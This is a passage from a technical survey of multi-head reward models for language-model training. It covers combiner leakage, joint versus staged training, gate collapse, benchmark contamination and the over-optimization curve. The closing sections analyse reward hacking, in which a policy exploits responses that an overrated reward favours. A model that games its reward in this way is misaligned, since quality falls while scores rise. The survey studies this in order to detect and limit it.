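If chosen responses lead by 0.3 on the mean attribute score and by 0.6 on the preference score, $c$ is 0.5. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a preference score of 3 guarantees a mean attribute score of at least 0.5, and a preference score of 2 guarantees at least 0. These are only minimums, so the response with the lower preference score could still have the higher mean attribute score. $\varepsilon$ depends on how much of the attribute heads is unrelated to the preference head, and it can be large enough to make the guarantee useless.

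The theorem does not show an advantage for joint training. Its proof treats the features as fixed and solves for each head separately, so it applies equally to heads fitted one after another on a frozen backbone. The theorem also does not cover overfitting, because it assumes unlimited data. The proof also replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a squared error, which can change the direction of the preference head's weights.

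According to the second theorem, which concerns training, SMORM's preference and attribute heads both have lower squared error than the same heads trained alone, given enough data. The argument is that ratings and preferences both carry information about the backbone's parameters. For example, if estimating a parameter from preferences alone gives a variance of 0.010, and ratings add half as much information as the preferences, the variance falls to 0.0067.

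This advantage comes from using more labels. The theorem compares a model that learns from two sets of labels with models that learn from one, but a two-stage model such as ArmoRM also learns from both. The theorem also assumes that the model can represent true quality and that the attributes correlate positively with overall preference.

### What SMORM's accuracy results compare

The next table compares the heads' RewardBench scores after separate and joint training. The attribute score is the plain mean of the attribute heads.

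| Base model and data | Preference head, separate | Preference head, joint | Attribute heads, separate | Attribute heads, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

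Joint training improved both kinds of head in every row. The gains were larger for the attribute heads in all four cases, probably because rated responses are scarcer or noisier than preference pairs. The preference head beat the best version of GRM by only 0.3 to 1.5 points.

The relative weight of the two losses mattered little. SMORM's heads beat the separately trained ones at most settings. The attribute heads did slightly worse when the regression loss had a weight of 0.01, and the preference head did slightly worse when that weight was 10.

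Another experiment removed the advantage of extra labels by making the preference pairs from the ratings themselves. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, joint training raised the attribute heads' RewardBench score from 50.0 to 56.3 when trained on UltraFeedback and from 51.3 to 56.8 when trained on HelpSteer2. This suggests that the two losses complement each other even when their labels share noise. However, random guessing scores about 50 on RewardBench, so these were very weak reward models.

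The reward hacking experiment has a fairer comparison, between SMORM and the average of two separately trained models. Both used ratings and preferences, and SMORM did better. This favours a shared, jointly trained backbone over two separate ones. But neither method had a fitted combiner, so the result doesn't show whether joint training would beat a combiner fitted to out-of-fold scores from the same heads.

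*Pragma-VL* (2026) comes closer to that question by comparing two reward models for systems that process images and text. The sequential design first trains its attribute heads with squared error, while the joint design trains parallel heads together with squared error and the Bradley-Terry loss. *Pragma-VL* reports better preference accuracy for the joint design and attributes the improvement to what the heads learn from one another. A leak in the sequential design or a better backbone in the joint one could also contribute to such a gap.

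### Heads that make up for one another's errors

A loss on the combined reward alone gives the heads no reason to be accurate individually. Suppose two heads should both predict a rating of 3, and the reward is their average. Scores of 3 and 3 give the right reward, but so do scores of 5 and 1. For $K$ heads with an average score $\bar s$, the squared error splits into

$$(\bar s - y)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (s_k-y)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (s_k-\bar s)^2$$

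If two heads give scores of 5 and 1, their average error is 4 and the spread between them is also 4. The joint error is the average error minus the spread, so it is zero. Training on the joint error therefore rewards disagreement between the heads, whether or not that disagreement reflects anything useful.

In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) studied this effect in groups of neural networks that predict the same label. They trained the networks either separately or jointly, on the loss of the combined prediction, and evaluated the combined prediction in both cases. On ImageNet, separate training was more accurate for all eight network designs, by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points. For example, five ResNet-18 networks classified 68.1% of images correctly after separate training and 62.7% after joint training.

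Their explanation, which they call learner collusion, is that jointly trained networks shift their predictions in opposite directions so that the shifts cancel. They tested it on four regression datasets by gradually moving from separate to joint training. As training became almost fully joint, the disagreement between networks rose sharply, often well above the combined prediction's squared error. Subtracting a constant from each network's predictions typically removed about half of this disagreement. Removing some of the networks at test time hurt jointly trained groups much more than separately trained ones, because the remaining errors no longer cancelled.

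Collusion doesn't always reduce accuracy. On one of the four datasets, where the task was to predict the performance of Facebook posts, it had almost no effect on test error. Jeffares and colleagues tried to prevent collusion by randomly switching off networks during training. This reduced the disagreement but made each network weaker, so the combined accuracy didn't improve.

The main danger for a reward model is that its heads lose their meaning. In the toothache example, response A scored 3.6 for helpfulness and 1.5 for safety. If both heads have a weight of 0.5, joint training could swap the two scores without changing the reward, and response A would then look safe. A developer who later raised the weight on safety would make the policy favour such responses. Constant shifts are less dangerous because they cancel when the reward model compares two responses.

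SMORM has some protection because each head has its own loss and must predict its own label. This resembles the separate training in Jeffares et al., except that SMORM's heads share a backbone. The warning in that paper applies more directly to a model that trains its heads only through the combined reward.

### When joint training helps

Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, found that the result depends on how powerful each component is. They mixed the two losses in different proportions:

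$$L_\lambda = \lambda L(\text{combined prediction}) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_k L(\text{prediction } k)$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the networks train separately, and at $\lambda = 1$ they train only to improve the combined prediction. One experiment used groups of DenseNets, a type of image network, to classify photographs into 100 categories. The table gives the percentage of test images that each group misclassified.

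| Training | 16 small networks | 8 medium networks | 4 large networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, with a plain average | 25.0 | 19.9 | 17.8 |
| Equal mix of both losses | 23.5 | 20.0 | 18.8 |
| Joint loss only | 29.6 | 25.7 | 22.1 |
| Separate, with a fitted combiner | 28.3 | 23.4 | 21.4 |

The fitted combiner beat fully joint training in all three columns, but a plain average of separately trained networks beat both. Webb and colleagues don't say whether they trained the combiner on held-out predictions. Large image networks can fit their training images almost perfectly, so leakage could explain why the fitted combiner did worse than the plain average.

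With large networks, fully joint training made one network dominate while the others performed badly. The dominant network was the most accurate by the end of the third pass through the data, so a developer can detect this early by comparing the networks' individual errors.

Very small networks showed the opposite pattern. Webb and colleagues divided about 815,000 parameters among 256 networks with four hidden units each and trained them to classify pictures of clothing. Separate training gave an error of 16.3%. Training with $\lambda = 0.95$ gave 10.3%, close to the 10.2% of one large network with the same number of parameters. Networks this small can't solve the task alone, so they benefit from dividing it up.

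A reward model has features of both cases. Its linear heads are small, but a trainable backbone gives them a lot of capacity. If the heads are linear and the combiner is a weighted sum, the reward is simply

$$R(x,y) = \Big(\sum_k w_k v_k\Big)^\top f(x,y)$$

where $v_k$ is the list of weights in head $k$. Training only on the combined reward is then equivalent to training one linear head, and the individual scores have no definite meaning.

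A small loss on each component can prevent this. For a simple version of their mixed loss, Webb and colleagues showed that the curvature is $1/(1-\lambda)$ times as large for changes in the average prediction as for changes in individual predictions that cancel out. That is 10 times at $\lambda = 0.9$ and 100 times at $\lambda = 0.99$. At $\lambda = 1$, changes that cancel out don't affect the loss at all. On the clothing pictures, $\lambda = 0.99$ matched the accuracy of fully joint training, and the group stayed accurate even with more than half of its networks removed. For a reward model, the equivalent is to keep a loss on each attribute's ratings while training the combined reward on preferences.

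### Gates that collapse onto one head

A gate adds another risk to joint training. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the size of a head's update is proportional to its gate weight, so a head with a weight of 0.7 gets updates seven times as large as one with a weight of 0.1. It improves faster, so the gate gives it still more weight, and eventually the other heads stop learning.

In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for simulated robots using annotators' comparisons of short movement sequences. The annotators often disagreed. The reward model has four experts that each score a sequence, and a gate that weights the experts based on that sequence. A single optimization trains the experts and the gate. Without a countermeasure, the gate settled on one expert within 1,000 passes through the data.

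The countermeasure is a load-balancing term, which penalizes a batch of sequences $B$ if the gate uses some experts more than others:

$$L_{\mathrm{bal}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} g_k(i) - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2$$

With four experts, the term is 0.75 when one expert receives all the weight and zero when the average weights are equal. The gate can still give one expert all the weight for a particular sequence, as long as other sequences use other experts. Yuan and colleagues multiplied the term by 0.01, so complete collapse adds only 0.0075 to the loss.

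The policies averaged 77.4 on six movement tasks with one expert and 84.3 with four. But on a door-opening task, success fell from 80.8% to 74.7%. When the researchers flipped a further 30% of the labels, the four-expert model kept 88% of its original score and the single-expert model kept 74%. A jointly trained gate can therefore tolerate noisy labels, but the researchers also guarded against overfitting. They trained for 10,000 passes and kept the version with the lowest loss on a held-out tenth of the data.

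Load balancing suits experts that start without assigned roles. It suits named attributes less well, because verbosity and safety shouldn't necessarily have the same average weight. ArmoRM doesn't need it to protect its heads, which are frozen and can't deteriorate when the gate gives them little weight. In a jointly trained reward model, a loss on each head's ratings provides similar protection, though the gate could still give an accurate head little weight.

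### Refitting the combiner after joint training

Developers can combine the two approaches by training the backbone and heads jointly, freezing them, and then fitting a new combiner. This keeps the benefit of a shared backbone, but it avoids the leak only if the prompts used to fit the combiner were not used in any earlier stage.

Zhang and colleagues added a gate to SMORM in this way, but fitted it to the same preference pairs they had used to train the backbone. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.0 on RewardBench with the gate, compared with 79.9 for a plain average of the attribute heads using the same base model and datasets, so the gate appears to have added about nine points. With Llama 3.1 8B and the Skywork80K pairs, the gated model scored 90.4, the same as ArmoRM, though its heads were trained on 20,000 rated responses and ArmoRM's on 585,000.

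A gate trained on reused data can therefore be much better than equal weights. But the backbone had already been trained on the gate's labels, so a gate fitted to held-out pairs might have learned better weights.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, used a similar sequence with experts inside the backbone. They copied the feed-forward parts of a language model's layers into eight experts each and trained the result on preferences. One expert in each layer is always active with a weight of 0.75, and the other seven share the remaining 0.25. After training, Fu and Xue froze the experts and fitted new weights for the seven, then merged all eight into one set of parameters:

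$$\Theta_{\mathrm{merged}} = 0.75\,\Theta_0 + \sum_{e=1}^{7} g_e\,\Theta_e, \qquad \sum_{e=1}^{7} g_e = 0.25$$

The 1,000 preference pairs for this last fit came from the reward model's own training data, which had already been used three times to train the experts. But the fit had little room to change the weights, which started at 0.036 each and were trained for at most 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.0001. If Fu and Xue used the Adam optimizer here, as in the main training, a weight could rise only to about 0.037. The fit could therefore hardly suffer from the leak or improve on equal weights.

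With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the gold reward collapsed during PPO when an ordinary reward model was used. With the merged model, it also fell after its peak but stayed much higher. The gains probably came from training and merging the experts, since the fitted weights barely changed. The merged model took about two hours to train, compared with one for the ordinary model and four for a group of four separate reward models. It scored responses as fast as the ordinary model, while the group took four times as long.

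### Leakage, cost and ease of adding a head

The table assumes that the heads have attribute ratings and the combiner learns from preference pairs. Costs are in full trainings of the backbone.

| Scheme | Leakage | Meaning of the heads | Cost | Data for the combiner | Adding a head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages, in-sample scores | Yes, in proportion to the label noise that the heads absorb | Set by the ratings | 1 | All pairs | Fit the head, then refit the combiner |
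| Two stages, out-of-fold scores from five folds | None, if the copies include the backbone or the backbone is clean | Set by the ratings | 5, or about 1 with a frozen backbone | All pairs | Fit the head and its five copies, then refit the combiner |
| Joint, with a loss on the reward only | No second fit, but every part can learn label noise | Can drift | 1 | All pairs except a validation set | Retrain everything |
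| Joint, with a loss on each head too | No second fit, but every part can learn label noise | Largely set by the ratings | 1 | All pairs except a validation set | Retrain everything |
| Joint, then a combiner fitted to held-out pairs | None, if the prompts are new to every part | Largely set by the ratings, if each head has its own loss | About 1 | Held-out pairs only | Fit the head on the frozen backbone, then refit the combiner |

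Out-of-fold scores take little compute with a frozen backbone, but freezing it can reduce accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with 400,000 preference pairs, a plain preference model ranked 63.8% of Unified-Feedback's test pairs correctly with a frozen backbone and 72.1% with a fine-tuned one. SMORM's preference head reached 76.0%.

For a weighted sum, joint training followed by a held-out fit is therefore a good compromise. Setting aside a tenth of UltraFeedback's prompts would give the combiner about 6,400, and the backbone would still train on the other 90%. A large gate needs far more prompts than that, so a developer who wants one can use out-of-fold scores, or train the gate jointly and use a validation set to decide when to stop training.

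## How can an overfitted combiner be detected?

The most reliable way to detect an overfitted combiner is to test it on prompts that no part of the reward model has trained on. An ordinary held-out split often doesn't meet this condition, because the developer excludes the test prompts from the combiner's training data but not from the data used to train the heads or the backbone.

### Why a held-out split can miss the fault

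In the earlier two-head example, head B had absorbed label noise, and a combiner fitted to in-sample scores learned weights of −1 and 2 instead of the correct 1 and 0. Suppose a developer tests both sets of weights on held-out preference pairs labeled from the ratings. The table shows how often each set's ranking matches the label if quality and noise are normally distributed.

| Held-out pairs | Weights of −1 and 2 | Weights of 1 and 0 |
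|---|---|---|
| New to the combiner, but the heads trained on them | 100% | 75% |
| New to the combiner and the heads | 67% | 75% |

The wrong weights look perfect if the heads trained on all of the held-out pairs, and they still score better than the right weights if the heads trained on more than a quarter of them.

A gate has the same problem when prompts recur. UltraFeedback has up to six pairs per prompt, so if a developer holds out a random tenth of the pairs, almost every held-out pair shares its prompt with a pair in the training data. A gate that has memorized the prompt will do well on both the training and held-out pairs. Keeping all of a prompt's pairs on one side of the split prevents this, as it does when making folds.

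Splitting by prompt doesn't help when the training and held-out parts share the same flaw. The gate of the 27-billion-parameter Quantile Reward Model was trained on Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that about 30% of that dataset comes from a source where every rejected response contains a marker that opens a chat turn and no chosen response does. A reward model that relied only on the marker would score just as well on a random held-out part as on the training part.

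A less visible problem is that most of that dataset's labels come from ArmoRM. About 73% of the pairs are from Magpie, a family of synthetic datasets in which ArmoRM's scores determined which response was marked as chosen (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024, *Skywork-Reward*). A combiner that copies ArmoRM's mistakes will therefore agree with the held-out labels, and only labels from another source can reveal those mistakes.

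### Nested evaluation

In nested evaluation, the developer sets aside a test fold before training anything. The developer then uses only the remaining prompts for the whole procedure, which includes computing out-of-fold scores with inner folds, choosing penalties and stopping points, and doing the final retraining. The developer uses the test fold only once, at the end, and can repeat the process with a different test fold each time.

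*Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (Nikolaidis, Sachpekidis and colleagues, 2026) used this design to recognize aortic valves with two flaps instead of three in 90 heart ultrasound recordings, one per patient. Each of three outer folds held back 30 patients. On the other 60, the researchers used three inner folds to produce out-of-fold predictions from five video networks, and trained a combiner on those predictions. They then retrained the networks on all 60 patients and tested the stack on the 30 held back, where its accuracy averaged 89.4%. The design takes 60 training runs per random seed, because each of the five networks is trained three times on inner folds and once on all 60 patients, for each of the three outer folds.

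For a reward model, five outer folds with five inner folds each would take about as much compute as 20 full trainings. Replacing the outer folds with a single test set containing a tenth of the prompts would reduce that to about 4.5. If the backbone is frozen, the developer can compute its features once and repeat only the steps that take little compute.

The video networks were pretrained on general footage of human activities, so their pretraining probably leaked no information about the patients. Reward models often start from a backbone already trained on public preference data. In that case, nested evaluation of the heads and combiner still measures the leak through the heads, but the backbone may already have been trained on every test fold.

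When the backbone's training data are public, the developer can test the combiner on data the backbone wasn't trained on. For ArmoRM, the developer could use the pairs from PRM-Phase-2, a collection of worked mathematics solutions, because neither the heads nor the backbone's preference training used them. The developer could refit the gate on some of the problems and test it on the rest, though this would cover only mathematics.

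A text search can remove known overlap from other datasets. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) removed training examples that shared any run of 13 words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt, but about 23% of the flagged examples were false alarms. Such a search can also miss paraphrases.

If nobody outside the company knows what the backbone was trained on, the safest test uses new prompts, responses and labels. Lambert describes an easier check in which researchers slightly change the questions in an existing benchmark. A model that does much better on the original wording has probably been trained on it.

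A fresh test set can be fairly small, because when two combiners score the same pairs, only the pairs they rank differently affect the comparison. If they disagree on 10% of 2,000 pairs, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a gap of two points but not half a point.

### Checks on the heads and the combiner

A developer who has out-of-fold scores can fit the combiner twice on the same pairs, once to those scores and once to in-sample scores. If the leak is harmless, the two combiners should rank unseen pairs almost identically. Comparing individual weights is less informative, because weight can shift between similar heads without changing the reward. Adding up the weights of similar heads before comparing shows which groups gain weight from in-sample scores. A leak gives extra weight to heads that fit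 a lot of label noise, so a shift towards heads with few ratings per feature is a warning sign.

Comparing a gate's weights on similar prompts from different sources can help reveal overfitting. For example, the gate might give the CodeUltraFeedback heads a total weight of 0.6 on CodeUltraFeedback prompts, but only 0.3 on similar programming prompts from elsewhere. Both sets of prompts require skill at judging code, so that skill can't explain the difference.

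Each head's errors on seen and unseen prompts show how much noise it has absorbed. For a linear head with average leverage $h$ on fixed features, the leave-one-out formula gives

$$\frac{\text{error variance on training responses}}{\text{error variance on new responses}} \approx (1-h)^2$$

The leverage of 0.27 estimated for ArmoRM's Argilla-Capybara head gives a ratio of 0.53. If the measured ratio were 0.3 and the seen and unseen prompts were equally difficult, the backbone would probably have fitted noise too.

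Planting errors avoids that last assumption. Before training, the developer picks a random 2% of the ratings, then raises half by one point and lowers the other half by one point. The two groups should have the same average quality, so any difference between their average scores after training comes from the planted errors. Because the planted errors differ by two points, a difference of 0.3 points would mean that the head had absorbed 15% of the error. With 2,400 responses in each group and a score standard deviation of 1, the standard error of this share is about 1.4 percentage points, so the test can easily detect absorption of 10% but not of 2%. The measured share includes the backbone's contribution only if the backbone also trains on the altered ratings.

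Refitting the combiner on random resamples of the prompts shows how stable its weights are. But instability isn't good evidence of a leak, because similar heads make the weights unstable even when the scores are out-of-fold. Leaked weights can also be stable. In the two-head example, practically every resample gives weights of −1 and 2, because they fit every row exactly.

Poor calibration on unseen prompts can be a sign of an overfitted combiner. Among pairs where the reward model gives its preferred response a 90% chance, annotators should agree about 90% of the time. If they agree only 70% of the time, the reward scale is too large, and dividing the rewards by about 2.6 would correct it for that group. A leak is one possible cause, but *CORE-STACK+* argues that stacking often worsens calibration even without a leak. In its own test on ImageNet photographs, however, a ridge combiner was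 slightly better calibrated than the best single model, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.035 compared with 0.042.

The learned combiner should also beat equal weights and the best single head on unseen prompts. The single-head comparison matters because NVIDIA's model with only a helpfulness head did slightly better on RewardBench than its model with five heads. But a combiner can pass this test despite leakage. SMORM's gate clearly beat equal weights even though the backbone had already been trained on the gate's pairs.

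### RewardBench and its overlap with training data

Developers have mostly judged combiners by their scores on a single public benchmark. *RewardBench* (2024) tests whether a reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one on chat, reasoning and safety prompts. It has 2,985 items from 23 sources. The usual score is the mean accuracy over four categories, with mathematics and programming weighted equally within the Reasoning category.

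Many of RewardBench's prompts also appear in training data. While Liu and colleagues were writing their 2024 report, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 prompts in one Magpie dataset might overlap with the benchmark. A search for shared runs of at least seven words or word pieces then found the following matches.

| Training dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
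|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork 80K, original version | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, cleaned version | 460 | 445 |

All eight sources of Preference 700K were among the ten datasets used to train ArmoRM's backbone, and six were also used to train its gate.

The overlap didn't inflate Skywork's scores. When Liu and colleagues retrained their models on the cleaned data, the smaller model's score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger model's from 93.8 to 94.3. They suspect that many of the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench's preferences. Two datasets can share prompts but have different responses or labels.

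Prompt overlap could matter more for a gate, because the prompt is its only input. If a gate has memorized weights for a training prompt, it will apply them to RewardBench's responses to the same prompt. This raises the score only if the heads it weights heavily also rank those responses correctly. The Skywork models have no gate, so their results don't show whether this happens.

ArmoRM's mathematics data are worth checking separately. Its gate was trained on PRM-Phase-2, and RewardBench's mathematics subset is named "math-prm", which suggests a common origin but doesn't establish that any problem appears in both. The gate couldn't store the answers, but it could learn which heads tend to favour the correct solutions in that collection. In Wang and colleagues' original comparison, a different kind of preference model of the same size scored 94.7 on Reasoning without a gate, compared with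 ArmoRM's 97.3. Refitting the gate without PRM-Phase-2 would show how much of its advantage over fixed weights depends on those pairs.

### Tuning and selection on the benchmark

Developers can also overfit a benchmark by using it to make decisions. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA chose their attribute weights on RewardBench prompts, so a RewardBench score for a model with those weights is partly a training score. Chance probably inflates the score only slightly, because the ranking depends only on the ratios between three weights. A bigger concern is that the weights may suit RewardBench's particular mix of tasks. The team used separate data, a 5% validation portion of HelpSteer2, to decide when to stop training.

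Splitting the benchmark avoids the problem. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which refines written instructions for language-model judges, tuned them on 500 items from the newer RewardBench 2 and tested the results on the other 1,263.

Choosing the best of many submissions inflates the top score even if no developer tunes anything. By mid-2025 the RewardBench leaderboard listed 166 reward models. If each had a true accuracy of 92% and made independent errors, the best would score about 93.3% by luck. Real models make many of the same errors, which reduces this effect, but developers also try many versions before submitting one, which increases it. Liu and colleagues reached 96.8 in 2024 by filtering their data further, then withheld that model, partly because they couldn't tell whether the score reflected overfitting.

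High RewardBench scores may have become less informative. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the quality of the policies trained with them. *RewardBench 2* found that scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the paper's own, which were not tuned to either benchmark. It treats this as possible evidence that developers had optimized for the original.

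### How multi-head models do on newer tests

In July 2025, Liu and colleagues published results for many open reward models on RewardBench and six newer tests. Two of the multi-head models can be compared with the single-score models that supplied their backbones. The Skywork model in the table is the 27-billion-parameter version trained on the cleaned data.

| Test | ArmoRM's backbone | ArmoRM | Skywork backbone | Quantile Reward Model, 27B |
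|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.7 | 90.4 | 94.3 | 94.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.9 | 66.5 | 75.3 | 76.7 |
| PPE Preference (votes by chatbot users) | 63.1 | 60.6 | 63.6 | 52.3 |
| PPE Correctness (right and wrong answers) | 61.1 | 60.6 | 61.9 | 54.8 |
| RMB (49 kinds of real-world task) | 70.2 | 64.6 | 69.4 | 53.4 |
| RM-Bench (subtle errors and style) | 70.5 | 69.2 | 67.6 | 65.9 |
| JudgeBench (difficult factual and reasoning tasks) | 59.9 | 59.7 | 66.5 | 57.5 |
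| Average | 67.5 | 67.4 | 71.2 | 65.0 |

In both cases, adding heads and a gate raised the scores on RewardBench and its successor and lowered them on the other five tests. Some of ArmoRM's drops are too small to matter, but its score fell by 5.6 points on RMB and by 2.5 on PPE Preference, which has about 16,000 pairs. The Quantile Reward Model's scores fell far more and were close to random guessing on three tests.

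An overfitted combiner could produce this pattern, but so could other faults. The heads learn a limited set of attributes and may discard information that the backbone's single score had used. ArmoRM's heads also learned largely from GPT-4's ratings, which can differ from the votes of chatbot users. The 27-billion-parameter model's score dropped so much that an error in running it is also possible. Dorka's 8-billion-parameter version averaged 69.5 in the same comparison, so the method doesn't always do this badly.

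RM-Bench provides some evidence that the gate doesn't cause all of ArmoRM's errors. When the wrong response had the better style, ArmoRM chose the correct response 55.8% of the time. NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model, which has attribute heads but no gate, did so 56.1% of the time.

ArmoRM fell from 90.4 on RewardBench to 66.5 on RewardBench 2, but most of this drop is common to other reward models, which generally score about 20 points lower on the newer test. ArmoRM's backbone fell by 21.8 points, compared with 23.9 for ArmoRM. Most items in RewardBench 2 require the reward model to pick one correct response out of four, so guessing yields 25% instead of 50%. Even if the questions were no harder, a model that wins 90.4% of single comparisons would win three independent ones only about 74% of the time ($0.904^3$).

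ArmoRM beat its backbone by 3.6 points on RewardBench 2, where about 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from chatbot users. This suggests that ArmoRM's heads and gate learned something beyond the prompts in the original RewardBench.

### An experiment that would isolate the leak

A direct test would keep the heads and the form of the combiner the same and change only the scores the combiner learns from. UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts could be split into two training sets of 25,000 and a test set of 14,000. The final heads would train on the first training set in every version of the test.

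| Version | Prompts for the combiner | Heads that score them |
|---|---|---|
| In-sample | Set 1 | The final heads |
| Out-of-fold | Set 1 | Copies trained without the prompt being scored |
| Fresh data | Set 2 | The final heads |

All three combiners then use the final heads on the test set. The in-sample and out-of-fold versions learn from the same pairs and labels, so any difference between them comes from the scores. The gap between the out-of-fold and fresh-data versions shows how much worse a combiner does when it is trained on scores from slightly weaker copies of the heads. Repeating the experiment with sets 1 and 2 swapped would average out chance differences between their prompts.

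The backbone should have no earlier training on UltraFeedback. A second round could fine-tune a separate backbone on set 1 for each copy, to measure how much leaks through the features.

The experiment should also vary how much noise the heads absorb. With 4,096 features and four responses per prompt, 25,000 prompts give a linear head a leverage of 0.04, and a weighted sum would probably show no harm. With 3,750 prompts in each training set, the leverage is 0.27. Testing a weighted sum and a gate at both sizes would show where reuse starts to matter. If two combiners disagree on 10% of test pairs, detecting a one-point difference in accuracy with 80% probability takes about 7,800 pairs, so one pair from each test prompt would be enough.

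Using one annotator's ratings to train the heads and another's to decide the preference labels would help to identify the mechanism. HelpSteer2 allows this because it has at least three annotators per response. If the in-sample version then performs as well as the fresh-data version, shared label noise was the cause. If it still performs worse, the heads probably predict real quality better on the responses they were trained on than on new ones. The preferences in *HelpSteer2-Preference* are less suitable for this test because the same annotators rated both responses just before choosing between them. Even with different annotators, some shared noise would remain, since NVIDIA kept the ratings that agreed most closely.

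The last step is to use each version to select responses and to train a policy, and to have a separate judge score the quality of the results. Experiments in *RewardBench 2* suggest that best-of-n sampling would reveal differences more readily than reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of responses selected by best-of-16 sampling. With PPO, nine reward models whose benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7 all produced policies that averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on a set of standard tasks. Three versions of a combiner could therefore look the same after a PPO run even if their weights differed considerably.

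## What happens when a policy is trained against an overfitted combiner?

A policy trained against an overfitted combiner usually still improves, but by less than the increase in its reward would imply. Its quality falls only if it can find responses that the reward model greatly overrates, and such responses can exist even when the combiner's weights are correct. The available experiments use hand-set weights, plain averages or weights fitted to scores that can't leak, so they provide only indirect evidence about leakage.

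### Why optimization magnifies small errors

A reward model can be accurate on average and still mislead a policy, because optimization favours high-scoring responses, and some score high only because the reward model overrates them. Suppose two responses are equally good, but the reward model overrates one by half a point and underrates the other by half a point. Its average error is zero, yet best-of-two sampling always picks the overrated response. Wang and colleagues call this effect optimization amplification in their survey of reward hacking.

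Researchers usually measure the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which compares how likely the new policy $\pi$ and the original policy $\pi_0$ are to write the new policy's responses:

$$K = E_{\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

$K$ is measured in nats. For best-of-n sampling, $K = \log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.84 nats for 16 responses and about 10 nats for 60,000.

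### The over-optimization curve

The standard experiment comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels cost too much to measure quality throughout training, so they used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters as the source of truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from 90,000 of them. The researchers then optimized a policy against each of these smaller models. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. With $d = \sqrt{K}$, the gold reward followed these curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning:

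$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly errors reduce that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. With hypothetical values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold reward peaks at 1.25, at 6.25 nats or about 1,400 responses per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$.

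Training the reward model on four times as many pairs improved the gold score substantially, but making four passes over the same data left it unchanged. There was also weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimization, whatever their size. A combiner's loss on unseen prompts could therefore be a useful warning sign, provided that no part of the reward model was trained on those prompts.

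*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted their results when GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold reward, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Over-optimization can therefore occur without a separate reward model or a combiner.

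Gao and colleagues had found no simple formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If quality has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the developer has $M$ comparisons, the gain in quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.001$, the second term is 6.4 nats, and optimizing beyond that can't raise the limit. Doubling the data adds only 0.7 nats. Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root-logarithmic form with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

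The bound holds however the developer fits the reward model, so better combiner weights can bring a policy closer to the limit but can't raise it. However, the proof treats the quality of every response as an independent draw, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. The 6.4 nats shouldn't be read as a practical setting, because real reward models generalize between responses.

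### Best-of-16 with the two heads

The earlier two-head example shows how much quality the wrong weights can cost. On new responses, head A outputs $s$ and head B outputs $s + 0.5e'$. Suppose that the quality $s$ and the noise $e'$ are normally distributed with variance 1 and independent across responses. The best of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so a reward with standard deviation $\sigma_R$ averages $1.77\,\sigma_R$ for the chosen response, while the true quality averages

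$$1.77 \times \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, R)}{\sigma_R}$$

| Scores used to fit the combiner | Weights on A and B | Reward of the chosen response | True quality of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-fold | 1 and 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| In-sample, with weights non-negative and summing to one | 0 and 1 | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| In-sample, unconstrained | −1 and 2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

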